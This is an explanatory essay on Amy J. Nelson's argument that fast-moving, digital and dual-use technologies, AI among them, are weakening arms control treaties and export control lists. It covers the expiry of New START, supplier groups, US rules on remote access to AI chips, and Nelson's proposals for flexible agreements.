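# Amy J. Nelson on emerging technologies, AI and the erosion of arms control

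## Amy J. Nelson's career and the basics of arms control

Amy J. Nelson is a political scientist in Washington, D.C., who studies arms control, meaning the agreements, organisations and processes by which states limit or regulate weapons. Nelson's central claim is that new technology is weakening these arrangements, because weapons-relevant inventions now arrive faster than diplomats can write rules for them and more of them travel as computer files, which customs officers cannot stop at a border. In *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control*, an essay for the security and law site Lawfare, Nelson (2022) counted some applications of artificial intelligence among the technologies that escape existing controls, along with malware and design files for 3D printers. Nelson also recognises that governments weaken arms control when they break treaties or withdraw from them. In the book *The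 Arms Control Paradox* (2026), Nelson argues that growing uncertainty in the world increases states' need for agreements while making those agreements harder to reach.

### From the laboratory to export controls

Nelson studied uncertainty before turning to weapons. Nelson's 2021 curriculum vitae, on the website of the think tank Brookings, lists a philosophy degree from Stanford and then a job at New York University's Laboratory of Neuroeconomics in 2003 and 2004. There Nelson ran an experiment on how people make decisions, using brain scans and tests of 15 subjects. In 2010 Nelson and four co-authors published "Neural Representation of Subjective Value under Risk and Ambiguity" in the *Journal of Neurophysiology*. Risk and ambiguity both recur in Nelson's later work. Risk means that the odds are known, as when a gambler draws from an urn known to hold 50 red and 50 blue balls. Economists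 speak of ambiguity when the odds are unknown, as when nobody has told the gambler the mix of colours. Nelson's writing on arms control mostly uses the word "uncertainty" for ambiguity.

In *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, Nelson (2013) asked how missing information affects arms control negotiations. Nelson built a dataset of talks and agreements between 1945 and 2010 on nuclear, conventional, biological and chemical weapons, and used it to test what helps states reach an agreement and what helps the agreement last.

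From September to December 2011, Nelson worked in Vienna with the US arms control delegation to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which was trying to modernise a treaty on conventional forces. Nelson's personal website describes the role as delegation member, while the CV lists it as intern.

From December 2013 to August 2015, Nelson worked as a contract policy analyst in the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which regulates American arms exports. Nelson assessed how emerging technologies affected the existing export rules and helped to update them. Of all Nelson's posts, this one relates most closely to the later argument, which is largely about export rules that fall behind. By the end of 2015, Nelson was a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had published an article on 3D printing and nuclear proliferation, and had begun the book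 manuscript.

Nelson spent the year from July 2017 on a fellowship at the German Council on Foreign Relations in Berlin, studying how Germany develops military and dual-use technology and whether it might work with the United States to stop new weapons technologies from spreading. From August 2018 to August 2021, Nelson was at National Defense University, the US military's graduate school in Washington, researching emerging technologies and advising the Defense Department on verifying future treaties. Nelson joined Brookings in September 2021 and is now listed as a former expert on its *Amy J. Nelson* page. According to New America's *Amy J. Nelson* page, Nelson now directs that think tank's Future Security Scenarios Lab. Nelson also teaches a course on weapons proliferation at Georgetown University.

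### The main works

Several of the central texts came from outside Brookings, the best-known of Nelson's employers. Nelson wrote *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2018) for the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), a University of Maryland institute where Nelson had been a research scholar since 2016. Nelson set out the erosion argument in a 2019 working paper, *Innovation Acceleration, Digitization, and the Arms Control Imperative*, posted on SSRN, an online repository for social science. The paper lists Nelson's affiliations as the German Council on Foreign Relations, National Defense University and CISSM. A peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Innovation acceleration, digitization, and the crisis of nonproliferation systems* (2021), followed in *The Nonproliferation Review*. The journal volume is dated June 2021, but Forum on the Arms Trade's *Amy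 Nelson* page dates the article 1 March 2022.

Nelson and the political scientist Alexander Montgomery published "The Rise of the Futurists" in Brookings' series on AI and national security in November 2020, ten months before Nelson's fellowship there began.

| Date | Work | Publisher | Nelson's post at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | "Neural Representation of Subjective Value under Risk and Ambiguity" (with four co-authors) | *Journal of Neurophysiology* | Doctoral student, Berkeley |
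| 2013 | *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* | University of California, Berkeley (dissertation) | Doctoral student, Berkeley |
| June 2017 | "Digital Dilemmas" | Stanley Foundation | CISSM |
| April 2018 | *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* | CISSM | Fellow in Berlin; CISSM |
| March 2019 | *Innovation Acceleration, Digitization, and the Arms Control Imperative* | SSRN (working paper) | National Defense University; CISSM |
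| November 2020 | "The Rise of the Futurists" (with Montgomery) | Brookings | National Defense University; CISSM |
| March 2022 (volume dated June 2021) | *Innovation acceleration, digitization, and the crisis of nonproliferation systems* | *The Nonproliferation Review* | Brookings |
| April 2022 | *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* | Lawfare | Brookings |
| December 2022 | "The PLA's Strategic Support Force and AI Innovation", on a branch of China's military, since dissolved | Brookings | Brookings |
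| May 2023 | "Why the United States should prioritize autonomous demining technology", on clearing landmines | *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | Brookings |
| September 2026 | *The Arms Control Paradox* | Stanford University Press | New America |

### Treaties, supplier groups and control lists

Nelson's argument concerns several kinds of arms control instrument, which work and fail in different ways. The most formal is the treaty, an agreement that legally binds states. For example, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and commits its members to the goal of disarmament. Article III.2 also requires them to control exports of the material and equipment used to make fissile material, the core ingredient of a bomb.

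That article does not list which pumps or machine tools it covers. Governments work out such details in supplier groups, where exporting countries agree on common rules for what they will sell and to whom. Exporters of nuclear technology formed one such group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. Its rules do not have the legal force of a treaty, so each member has to write them into its own law.

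A supplier group's main working document is its control list, which names the items and technologies whose export the group regulates. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that has covered conventional weapons since 1996, keeps a list that runs from battle tanks and helicopters to radar, sensors and lasers. Lasers are harder to regulate than tanks because they are a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses. A laser that measures distances for a surveyor can do the same for a tank gunner. Banning exports would badly damage ordinary trade, and leaving them uncontrolled would let anyone with money buy the technology for military use, so officials have to decide how powerful or precise a device must be before it needs a licence. They have to revisit that decision whenever the civilian product improves.

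Verification means the inspections, data exchange and monitoring used to check whether the parties keep an agreement. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, relied on it heavily. According to the political science site Good Authority, the treaty limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 launchers for them, deployed or not, and 1,550 warheads on the deployed weapons. It also gave each side's officials unprecedented access to check the other's compliance. The two governments regularly exchanged data and notifications, so each knew what it should expect to find.

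These examples serve different purposes. In the narrow sense, arms control limits what states hold, as New START's ceilings did. Nonproliferation, the NPT's main purpose, limits the spread of weapons to those who do not yet have them. Export control, a government's power to require a licence before a company ships a machine or emails a blueprint abroad, can serve either purpose. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group use it to keep states without nuclear weapons from getting what they need to build them. Wassenaar's members use it partly to prevent "destabilizing accumulations" of conventional arms, which is a concern about what states hold.

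Nelson uses "arms control" more broadly. The 2022 essay dates nuclear arms control from the NPT and treats supplier groups and their lists as parts of one arms control system. This makes sense because states designed the parts to work together, and a gap in one puts weight on the others. But it also means that a phrase such as "the erosion of arms control" can refer to two different events. A control list can go out of date, even if no government wants it to, or a treaty can end because a party leaves or its term runs out without renewal. Evidence that control lists are outdated does not necessarily show that treaties are ending.

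### The treaties in December 2026

The NPT remains in force, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement still exist. Arms control has mostly lost treaties that limited the major powers' arsenals or helped them monitor one another. The United States ended two of these by withdrawing, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) explains that in both cases the administration at the time judged that the treaty no longer served national security.

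| Treaty | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Limited American and Soviet missile defences | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Eliminated ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | The United States left in 2019 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty (1990) | Capped tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe | Russia left in 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
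| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Let members fly reconnaissance over one another at short notice | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021; the others remain |
| New START (2010) | Capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

Treaties have expired before without leaving a gap in limits. When START I, the first big reduction treaty, expired in December 2009, New START was months from signature, and a looser 2002 treaty stayed in force until New START replaced it on 5 February 2011, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records. No replacement was ready when New START expired in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) noted that the United States and Russia had no binding limits on their arsenals for the first time in many decades and were not negotiating new ones.

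Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for one more year, but the offer did not include a return to data exchanges and notifications (Woolf, 2026, *Four options for arms control after New START*). President Donald Trump at first called the offer a good idea. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, the United States never replied, and on the day the treaty expired Trump called for a new and "modernized" one instead. American officials want any successor treaty to include China. Cook (2026), in *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump*, puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, with a Pentagon estimate of more than 1,000 by 2030. China says the United States and Russia, which hold roughly 90 per cent of the world's nuclear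 weapons, should cut first.

New technology had only a modest part in this ending. Nelson had pointed out a real gap in 2022, when she noted that New START did not specifically include some of Russia's novel weapons. But the treaty had a fixed term, Russia's invasion of Ukraine broke off the talks that might have produced another, and the dispute over China kept them from restarting. The treaty's end, the most important recent loss in arms control, therefore supports Nelson's claim about technology less than its timing might suggest.

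Nine months later, on 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration set no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Lewis (2026) noted in *The 700 Club* that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had said much the same in January 2022, and that only the promise of a dialogue was new.

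Even that promise looked doubtful within a day. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reported in *Рябков* (2026) that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, whether with the United States alone or with China as well. Ryabkov added that it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing, and Nelson would presumably agree. A week after the summit, Eyal wrote in *Why the world faces a new nuclear arms race* (2026) that all three powers were still upgrading and expanding their arsenals.

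Nothing has replaced New START. As a stopgap, Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the same limit as in the old treaty. All three are already below that limit, and the pledge would need no inspections because satellites can count missiles and bombers. However, it would not cap warheads, and China could keep building towards parity.

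## Why new technologies weaken arms control: the argument and its premises

Nelson's argument about technology mostly concerns a less visible layer of arms control than treaties such as New START: the supplier groups and their control lists. Across the 2019 working paper, the journal article and the 2022 Lawfare essay, it rests on five premises, which Nelson does not number:

1. Export controls work only while the control lists are current, because an item that is not on a list can cross borders freely.
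2. Companies and governments now produce weapons-relevant technology faster than the groups that maintain the lists can add it.
3. More and more of this technology is digital, whereas officials designed the controls for physical goods.
4. As files and software spread, states gain latency, the ability to build a weapon they do not yet have from technology they already hold.
5. Governments designed the agreements to work together, so a gap in one weakens the rest.

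Nelson concludes that the system as a whole is eroding. She wrote of "unmanageable conditions" in the 2019 abstract, but softened this slightly to "near-unmanageable" in the later journal article. The later phrase fits her advice better, because in both texts she urges governments to preserve the controls they have, which would be wasted effort if nobody could manage the problem.

### The three drivers, and where AI comes in

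Nelson calls faster innovation, digitization, and diffusion with latency the "drivers" of the problem. She describes them most fully in *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on Arms Control Regimes*, a set of slides from the Berlin fellowship of 2017–18. She attributed the faster innovation to armed forces asking for more new technology and to private companies developing consumer products that turn out to have military uses.

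Digitization covers both existing weapons, whose drawings and operating software manufacturers now keep as files, and some newer technologies, such as malware, that are digital from the start. People can email both the files and the newer technologies out of a country, which leads to digital diffusion.

Latency is harder to define. Nelson took the idea from researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The laboratory's *Strategic Latency Red White Blue* (2019) uses "strategic latency" for the potential of most technologies to do both good and harm. Nelson means something narrower, the "maturing potential" of technology a state has already acquired. For example, a state might obtain the design of a missile part years before it has the machine tools to make it, and outsiders would see little in the meantime.

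Nelson mentions artificial intelligence in a single phrase of the Lawfare essay and does not say how it escapes control, though she does explain this for some of the other technologies she lists. Certain 3D printers go unregulated until a group adds them to its list. Malware mostly falls outside the lists because regulators have trouble defining software. She was more specific about AI in the slides, describing it, machine learning and robotics as dual-use technologies that grew out of commercial work and spread quickly because they are digital and open-source. By that description, AI fits all three drivers. But she gave the fairly modest example of autonomous systems that, combined with software and communications equipment, can help a military carry out surveillance without a crew.

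### How governments used to close the gaps

Nelson describes two traditional ways to repair arms control. In regime augmentation, governments add a new agreement or body to close a gap. In control-list modernization, they update a list to cover new technologies.

After the NPT entered into force, exporting countries formed the Zangger Committee to work out which nuclear goods the treaty required them to control. After India's 1974 nuclear test, they added the Nuclear Suppliers Group to cover dual-use technology, but the group did not keep its control list up to date until the early 1990s.

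Nelson gives two reasons for the update that followed. In the essay she attributes it to Iran's exploiting unregulated technology for its young nuclear programme, and in the slides to the crisis over Iraq's weapons programme. Her collaborator Montgomery (2020), in *Double or Nothing?*, also points to Iraq, whose secret programme came to light after the Gulf War. Iraq is probably the better explanation, since the timing fits.

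This history only partly supports Nelson's case. According to a note in her journal article, the Zangger Committee updated its list regularly while the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not. Both bodies faced the same technology, arriving at the same pace, so the lag must have had some other cause, perhaps inattention. Nelson also observed in the slides that updates often succeed in response to a crisis but rarely otherwise. Repairs to the older system therefore came late, usually after someone had exploited the gap. To establish that the system is now eroding, one would have to show that the lag is growing, not just that it exists.

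### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Nelson's main example of a repair gone wrong is the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 attempt to control intrusion software, which breaks into computers and networks. The members wanted to keep oppressive governments from using such software to spy on their own citizens or launch cyberattacks.

The problem was that the proposed controls applied to "cybersecurity items", a phrase broad enough to cover ordinary defensive software. A program that watches a network for intruders does many of the same things as one that spies on the network's users, and a tool that installs security patches has to access other people's computers.

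Security companies objected strongly. They warn one another about new attacks, and many run "bug bounty" programmes that pay researchers, often abroad, to report flaws in their products. Under the broad wording, a researcher might have needed an export licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own software.

The White House called for a fresh start in 2015. In the notes to her article, Nelson cites a December 2016 Associated Press report that the United States had failed to renegotiate the rule, and in her slides from the Berlin year she still describes the discussion as ongoing. In April 2022 she wrote that governments had successfully negotiated the controls.

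Fixing this one entry took several years, and Nelson treats the episode as emblematic of what happens when dual-use technology comes from the private sector. But the delay arose because governments had agreed on a bad definition and the people who could have corrected it objected only afterwards, not because hacking tools changed during the negotiations. Working faster might have produced the same definition sooner, so Nelson's call for continuous industry participation fits this case better than her call for speed.

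### Is technology really outrunning the lists?

To support the claim that innovation is accelerating, Nelson's article cites Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a futurist's book about computers exceeding human intelligence, and a 2021 report on technology and innovation by the UN's trade and development body. This support is thin because the book is largely a forecast, the report is a general survey, and neither compares how fast weapons-relevant inventions arrive with how fast the lists are updated.

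According to more recent figures from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security nonprofit, the telephone took 50 years to reach 50 million users, the internet took seven and ChatGPT took less than two months (NTI, 2025). These figures measure how fast people adopt a product, not how often someone invents one, and ChatGPT could spread quickly because its users already had computers and internet connections. Still, fast adoption gives regulators less time to act before a technology is widespread.

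Nelson's argument may not depend on invention speeding up. If a group stops updating its list, even a steady rate of invention will leave the list out of date, so it matters whether the groups have been updating their lists.

Wassenaar's members still revise their lists every year. At their December 2025 meeting in Vienna, they updated entries including those for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) reports that the new lists came out the next day. None of the chair's examples concerns AI or advanced chips.

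The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group formed in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles and the technology behind them, has also changed gradually. Its members worked to bring drones onto their control list in 1992 and added mission software for missiles in 2016, so control lists can cover digital items. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the missile regime, Wassenaar and the other two main supplier groups all managed to make incremental updates in 2025.

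SIPRI also reports that Wassenaar has been held back because it decides by consensus and Russia, a member, vetoed several proposed additions. WorldECR (2024), a publication on export controls, had earlier described frustration with the unanimity rule and with having only one plenary meeting a year, and reported that the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia. For the additions Russia vetoed, experts had already identified the technology and drafted the controls.

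Other governments then acted without the group. Helder reported in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* that the European Union updated its own list in September 2025 to reflect decisions by all four supplier groups. A year later it added chipmaking equipment, some advanced computing chips and items linked to 3D printing. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), that update included commitments that EU members had accepted within Wassenaar beyond the group's formal decisions.

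China, which does not belong to Wassenaar, also keeps its own export control list. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) describes licence requirements, in force since 18 November, for drone autopilots, engines and some of the technology for making drones.

Governments can still write controls for new technology, and often do, but they now do so together less often. This matters because a buyer refused in one country can try another with a shorter control list. Russia's veto and the consensus rule explain the decline in joint controls better than the pace of invention does.

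### Whether a file is enough

Montgomery accepts much of Nelson's argument. In *Double or Nothing?*, which Nelson commented on in draft, Montgomery cites her work and agrees that the supplier groups find it extremely hard to keep pace and that none has robust procedures against digital diffusion. They disagree about how much that diffusion matters.

Montgomery describes four ways a state can acquire foreign technology: buying it, receiving it from a friendly government, stealing it, or copying something that another country has shown to be possible. The state still has to put the invention into production and then reorganise its forces to use it. This takes money, engineers, industry and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and cannot write down.

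China's J-20 fighter is one of Montgomery's examples. Its builders drew on cyber espionage, help from Russia and Israel, and fighters to take apart, yet by Montgomery's account in 2020 the plane was still inferior to the American F-22 in stealth, engines and avionics.

Montgomery cites a dataset that counts at least 14 transfers of uranium enrichment or plutonium reprocessing technology between 1958 and 2002. China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea received such help and went on to build nuclear weapons. Libya, Iraq and Egypt never properly adopted what they received. Algeria, Iran, Japan, Brazil and Taiwan did adopt the technology, which gave them latency in Nelson's sense, but none of them ended up with a bomb, in some cases because the government had no strong reason to go further.

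In a later essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery goes further and argues that diffusion can slow proliferation. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan took about six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler designs themselves took an average of two. Because Khan's customers used the same parts, British and American intelligence could follow the shipments, and in 2003 they arranged the interception of a ship carrying parts to Libya. Montgomery expects new technologies to have little net effect, because governments tighten their controls whenever they discover a new way to get nuclear weapons.

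This reply has limits. Pakistan did get the bomb, and the interception depended on physical parts being in a ship's hold, whereas a 3D printer might remove the need to ship them. Montgomery answers that a printed centrifuge gives off as much heat as any other, and that somebody still has to order the special metal powders, some of which already require a licence. This is a good answer, and it also weakens Nelson's premise about current lists, since a list that names a scarce ingredient can cover new uses its drafters didn't foresee.

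Nuclear weapons are also about the hardest weapons to copy. Montgomery concedes that digital diffusion is harder to stop for conventional dual-use items, and expects technologies such as autonomy to have larger effects than 3D printing. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, allows that some of these effects may strengthen defences. Experts can also share their skills remotely. China once hired a designer of the American B-2 bomber to work this way on a stealthy exhaust for its cruise missiles.

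AI could weaken Montgomery's objection further. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, refers to AI's capacity for "knowledge substitution", meaning that a model can supply expertise a weapons programme lacks. In 2020 Montgomery described AI as in its infancy, citing a 2012 blog post, but that judgement is out of date. A capable model can explain a design, find errors in it and suggest what to try next, though it cannot give a technician hands-on skill or a country a precision-engineering industry. It is unclear how much of the old barrier was a lack of advice and how much was a lack of practice, and the historical cases cannot settle this because nobody in them had such a model.

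### From outdated lists to broken treaties

The parts of the arms control system depend on one another. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, when Western governments replaced COCOM, their Cold War export control group, its atomic energy list went to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Experts from Wassenaar, the missile regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group still consult informally about their lists. Drones appear on the missile regime's list, and related goods appear on both of Wassenaar's lists. But this overlap can also limit the damage from a gap, because if one group misses a drone component, another may still cover it.

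Nelson also writes in the essay that the decay of control lists has "reinforced a broader trend" of treaty violations, suspensions and withdrawals. She does not explain how an outdated entry in Wassenaar's list would affect a government's decision to leave a treaty, and most of her examples look political. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran because it considered the terms too narrow and too weak, and the departures of the United States and Russia from the Open Skies Treaty had little to do with new technology outpacing the treaty's text. Technology played a larger part in the end of the INF Treaty, where the two countries argued over newer missiles and drones.

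Nelson partly grants the point. She describes arms control as "already embattled by compliance violations and withdrawals" and makes the weaker, more defensible claim that technology strains it further.

Past attempts at arms control don't show that new weapons are always the hardest to control, either. *AI and Arms Control*, a 2022 study of earlier attempts to restrict weapons, counts the ban on permanently blinding lasers as a success so far, while efforts to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities broke down in wartime. Those efforts failed because states at war wanted to use submarines and bombers, not because diplomats had overlooked them.

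### A recent test: renting AI chips from abroad

American controls on AI chips are a good test of the claim about digital technology. Nelson does not use this example, and her three texts predate the rule.

Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of most dual-use export controls, has increasingly restricted China's access to advanced computing chips. But a Chinese company could still use the same chips over the internet by renting time on them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, BIS has been trying for 15 years to clarify how export controls apply to cloud computing.

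A rule aimed at this route took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Operators must add up the computing power of linked data centres, so they cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between buildings. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later, even if its owner had no part in the original sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, and adds a separate licence requirement for chips going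 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Nelson's argument predicts this sort of gap well. Officials controlled the chips, users got the computing power remotely, and closing the gap took four years. But the way officials closed it counts against the idea that digital technology simply escapes control. Computing power comes from many expensive chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so officials could regulate the service by attaching conditions to the hardware. They could not do that with a design file, which anyone can copy for free.

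The November rule covers overseas data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had pointed out in May that Chinese firms could also rent computing power inside the United States, and that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage them to do so. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives, would close both routes by treating remote access as an export.

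Politics explains some of the delay. In January 2026 the government reopened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China while Congress was considering limits on remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the two moves sent mixed signals about American aims. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

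AI models come closer to what Nelson had in mind. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are a file. In January 2025 BIS added some weights to its control list as part of a wider rule, which it never enforced, and it deleted the entry in November 2026. But in 2026 the government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes. This was possible because Anthropic runs those models on servers it controls and can refuse a customer. Once a developer has published a model's weights for download, no export rule can retrieve the copies.

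## Managing uncertainty: verification, flexible agreements and rules for military AI

Nelson's remedy for the erosion of arms control is what she calls uncertainty management, which means designing agreements that keep working when capabilities, intentions and technology change unpredictably. She proposed it in her 2013 dissertation, before most of her writing on technology, and developed it in the 2018 paper *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*. It rests on the distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not.

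### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns of 100 balls, the first with 50 red and 50 black and the other with an unknown mix of the two colours. Most people choose the first urn when drawing a red ball wins $100, and most still choose it when a black ball wins instead.

No single belief about the unknown urn can justify both choices. A player who avoids it when betting on red presumably thinks it has fewer than 50 reds. But then it must have more than 50 blacks, and the player should want it when betting on black. People seem to dislike not knowing the odds, whichever colour they bet on.

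With the first urn, the player can calculate that the bet is worth $50 on average (0.5 × $100). With the unknown urn, the average could be anything from $0 to $100. A player who assumes an even mix also gets $50, but that figure comes from the assumption, not from knowledge of the urn.

Nelson argues that arms control negotiators are usually like someone facing the unknown urn. Intelligence agencies give them estimates of what a rival has and intends to do, but too much information is missing for anyone to have much confidence in them. Negotiators also cannot know whether a war elsewhere, an economic crisis or a change of leader will change the agreement's value. She criticises scholars who apply game theory to arms control for treating such guesses as known probabilities.

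Anyone who has to choose acts on some estimate, whether or not they write it down, as many decision theorists would reply. But Nelson is mainly concerned with how false confidence in that estimate affects the treaty.

### Shortcuts at the negotiating table

People who face unknown odds often put off the decision. When they cannot, they rely on mental shortcuts, and Nelson finds three that are specific to security. In worst-case thinking, negotiators plan around the most devastating outcome, such as a surprise attack. In limited-theatre thinking, they imagine a war confined to one region or one type of weapon. In low-complexity thinking, they compare whatever is easiest to count. Nelson cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who pointed out that measuring each side's weapons is much easier than estimating what they would do in a war.

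All this was visible in October 1986, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met for two days in Reykjavik. They exchanged proposals to eliminate whole categories of nuclear weapons. Nelson attributes these proposals largely to fear of "doomsday" scenarios. The two leaders discussed these weapons as if a nuclear war would involve no others, and they left out British and French intermediate-range weapons. Nelson grants that the omission was partly political, but thinks including them would also have made the talks too complex for two days.

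Reagan would not accept limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile defence system. "Who knows?" he said. "Governments change." The summit ended without an agreement, which Nelson blames on the dispute over missile defence, lingering suspicion, and a disagreement about how broad the deal should be.

Her example of worst-case thinking is less convincing. She writes that President Dwight Eisenhower's horror of atomic war led him to favour cutting the American arsenal unilaterally, but the arsenal grew more than tenfold during his presidency.

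According to Nelson, these shortcuts steer negotiators towards numerical ceilings, bans on particular weapons, and narrow, short agreements. Such deals are easier to reach because the two sides can argue about precise figures. She expects them to be less durable, since a ceiling on one weapon does not address new technology or a conventional war that turns nuclear.

### Do narrow agreements fail sooner?

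The evidence comes mainly from the dataset in Nelson's dissertation, which has 43 cases according to the abstract and 42 according to a chapter summary. She concludes that agreements last longer when they contain a wide range of terms, including confidence- and security-building measures such as data exchanges and advance notice of military exercises.

Nelson argues that Washington and Moscow were able to reach agreement in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) because its scope and duration were limited, but it brought only short-term benefits and did not last. By contrast, she credits the long survival of the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty to its intrusive confidence-building measures, which kept supplying information while the region's politics changed completely.

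Other treaties fit this pattern less well. SALT I also produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which covered a single kind of weapon and stayed in force for 30 years. The INF Treaty banned one class of missile and lasted 31 years. Russia stopped taking part in the treaty on conventional forces in 2007, about 15 years after it took effect.

A set of 40-odd cases is also small. Governments on good terms may be more willing both to sign broad agreements and to keep them. If so, their good relations, rather than the breadth of the text, would explain why the agreements lasted.

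Short agreements also have advantages. Nelson cites the political scientist Barbara Koremenos's finding that states tend to choose shorter terms for security agreements, and reads this as an attempt to limit potential losses. But a fixed term also helps the parties handle uncertainty, because it gives them a date on which to reconsider. Nelson accepts that a short agreement can serve as a stopgap when the parties mean to renegotiate. The risk is that they won't be talking when the agreement expires, as happened with New START.

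### Agreements that can change

Nelson borrows her model from research on companies. Individuals tend to avoid uncertainty, whereas firms often plan for it and try to absorb the consequences. Under this model, each side in an arms control negotiation should ask before the talks what might later wreck the agreement. During the talks, negotiators should spend less effort on trading concessions and more on finding out what the other side has and how it sees the problem.

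Her example is the 1974 meeting between Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev in Vladivostok. The Americans used it to learn about the make-up of the Soviet arsenal, and the two leaders agreed on a framework for the next treaty, SALT II. Hardliners complained that the meeting did little about the threat of a Soviet first strike.

The treaty should contain what the legal scholar Edwin Smith calls dynamic obligations, which the parties can adjust by consent as conditions change. For example, two countries might limit missiles above a certain range and agree to revisit the figure if a new engine lets smaller missiles fly as far. This would change the treaty's technical terms but not its purpose.

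Nelson favours standing consultative bodies to negotiate these adjustments. The ABM Treaty had the Standing Consultative Commission, and the treaties on conventional forces and Open Skies had similar bodies. These are closer to permanent committees of diplomats than to courts, although Nelson calls them "special tribunals".

Verification measures such as inspections and data exchanges are best known for giving early warning of cheating, but in this scheme they also give governments regular information about one another even when everyone complies. If a government announces that it is moving ten missiles to a repair plant, a rival that sees the movement in a satellite photograph need not wonder whether it is preparation for an attack. Nelson lists a preoccupation with catching defectors among the habits of risk reduction, so she would presumably judge a verification system partly by how much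 honest parties learn about one another from it.

Nelson's example of an agreement that could not adapt is the INF Treaty, which she and Justin Anderson treated in a 2019 article as successful but inflexible. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Negotiators had been stuck on how many Soviet SS-20 missiles equalled one American Pershing, and a total ban meant they no longer had to decide.

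But the ban did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it did not bind China, which built many ground-launched missiles in the banned range. Dynamic obligations might have helped with the later argument over whether armed drones counted as missiles. They would have helped less with the main American complaint, that Russia had secretly developed a banned missile. And no adjustment agreed between the United States and Russia could have bound China.

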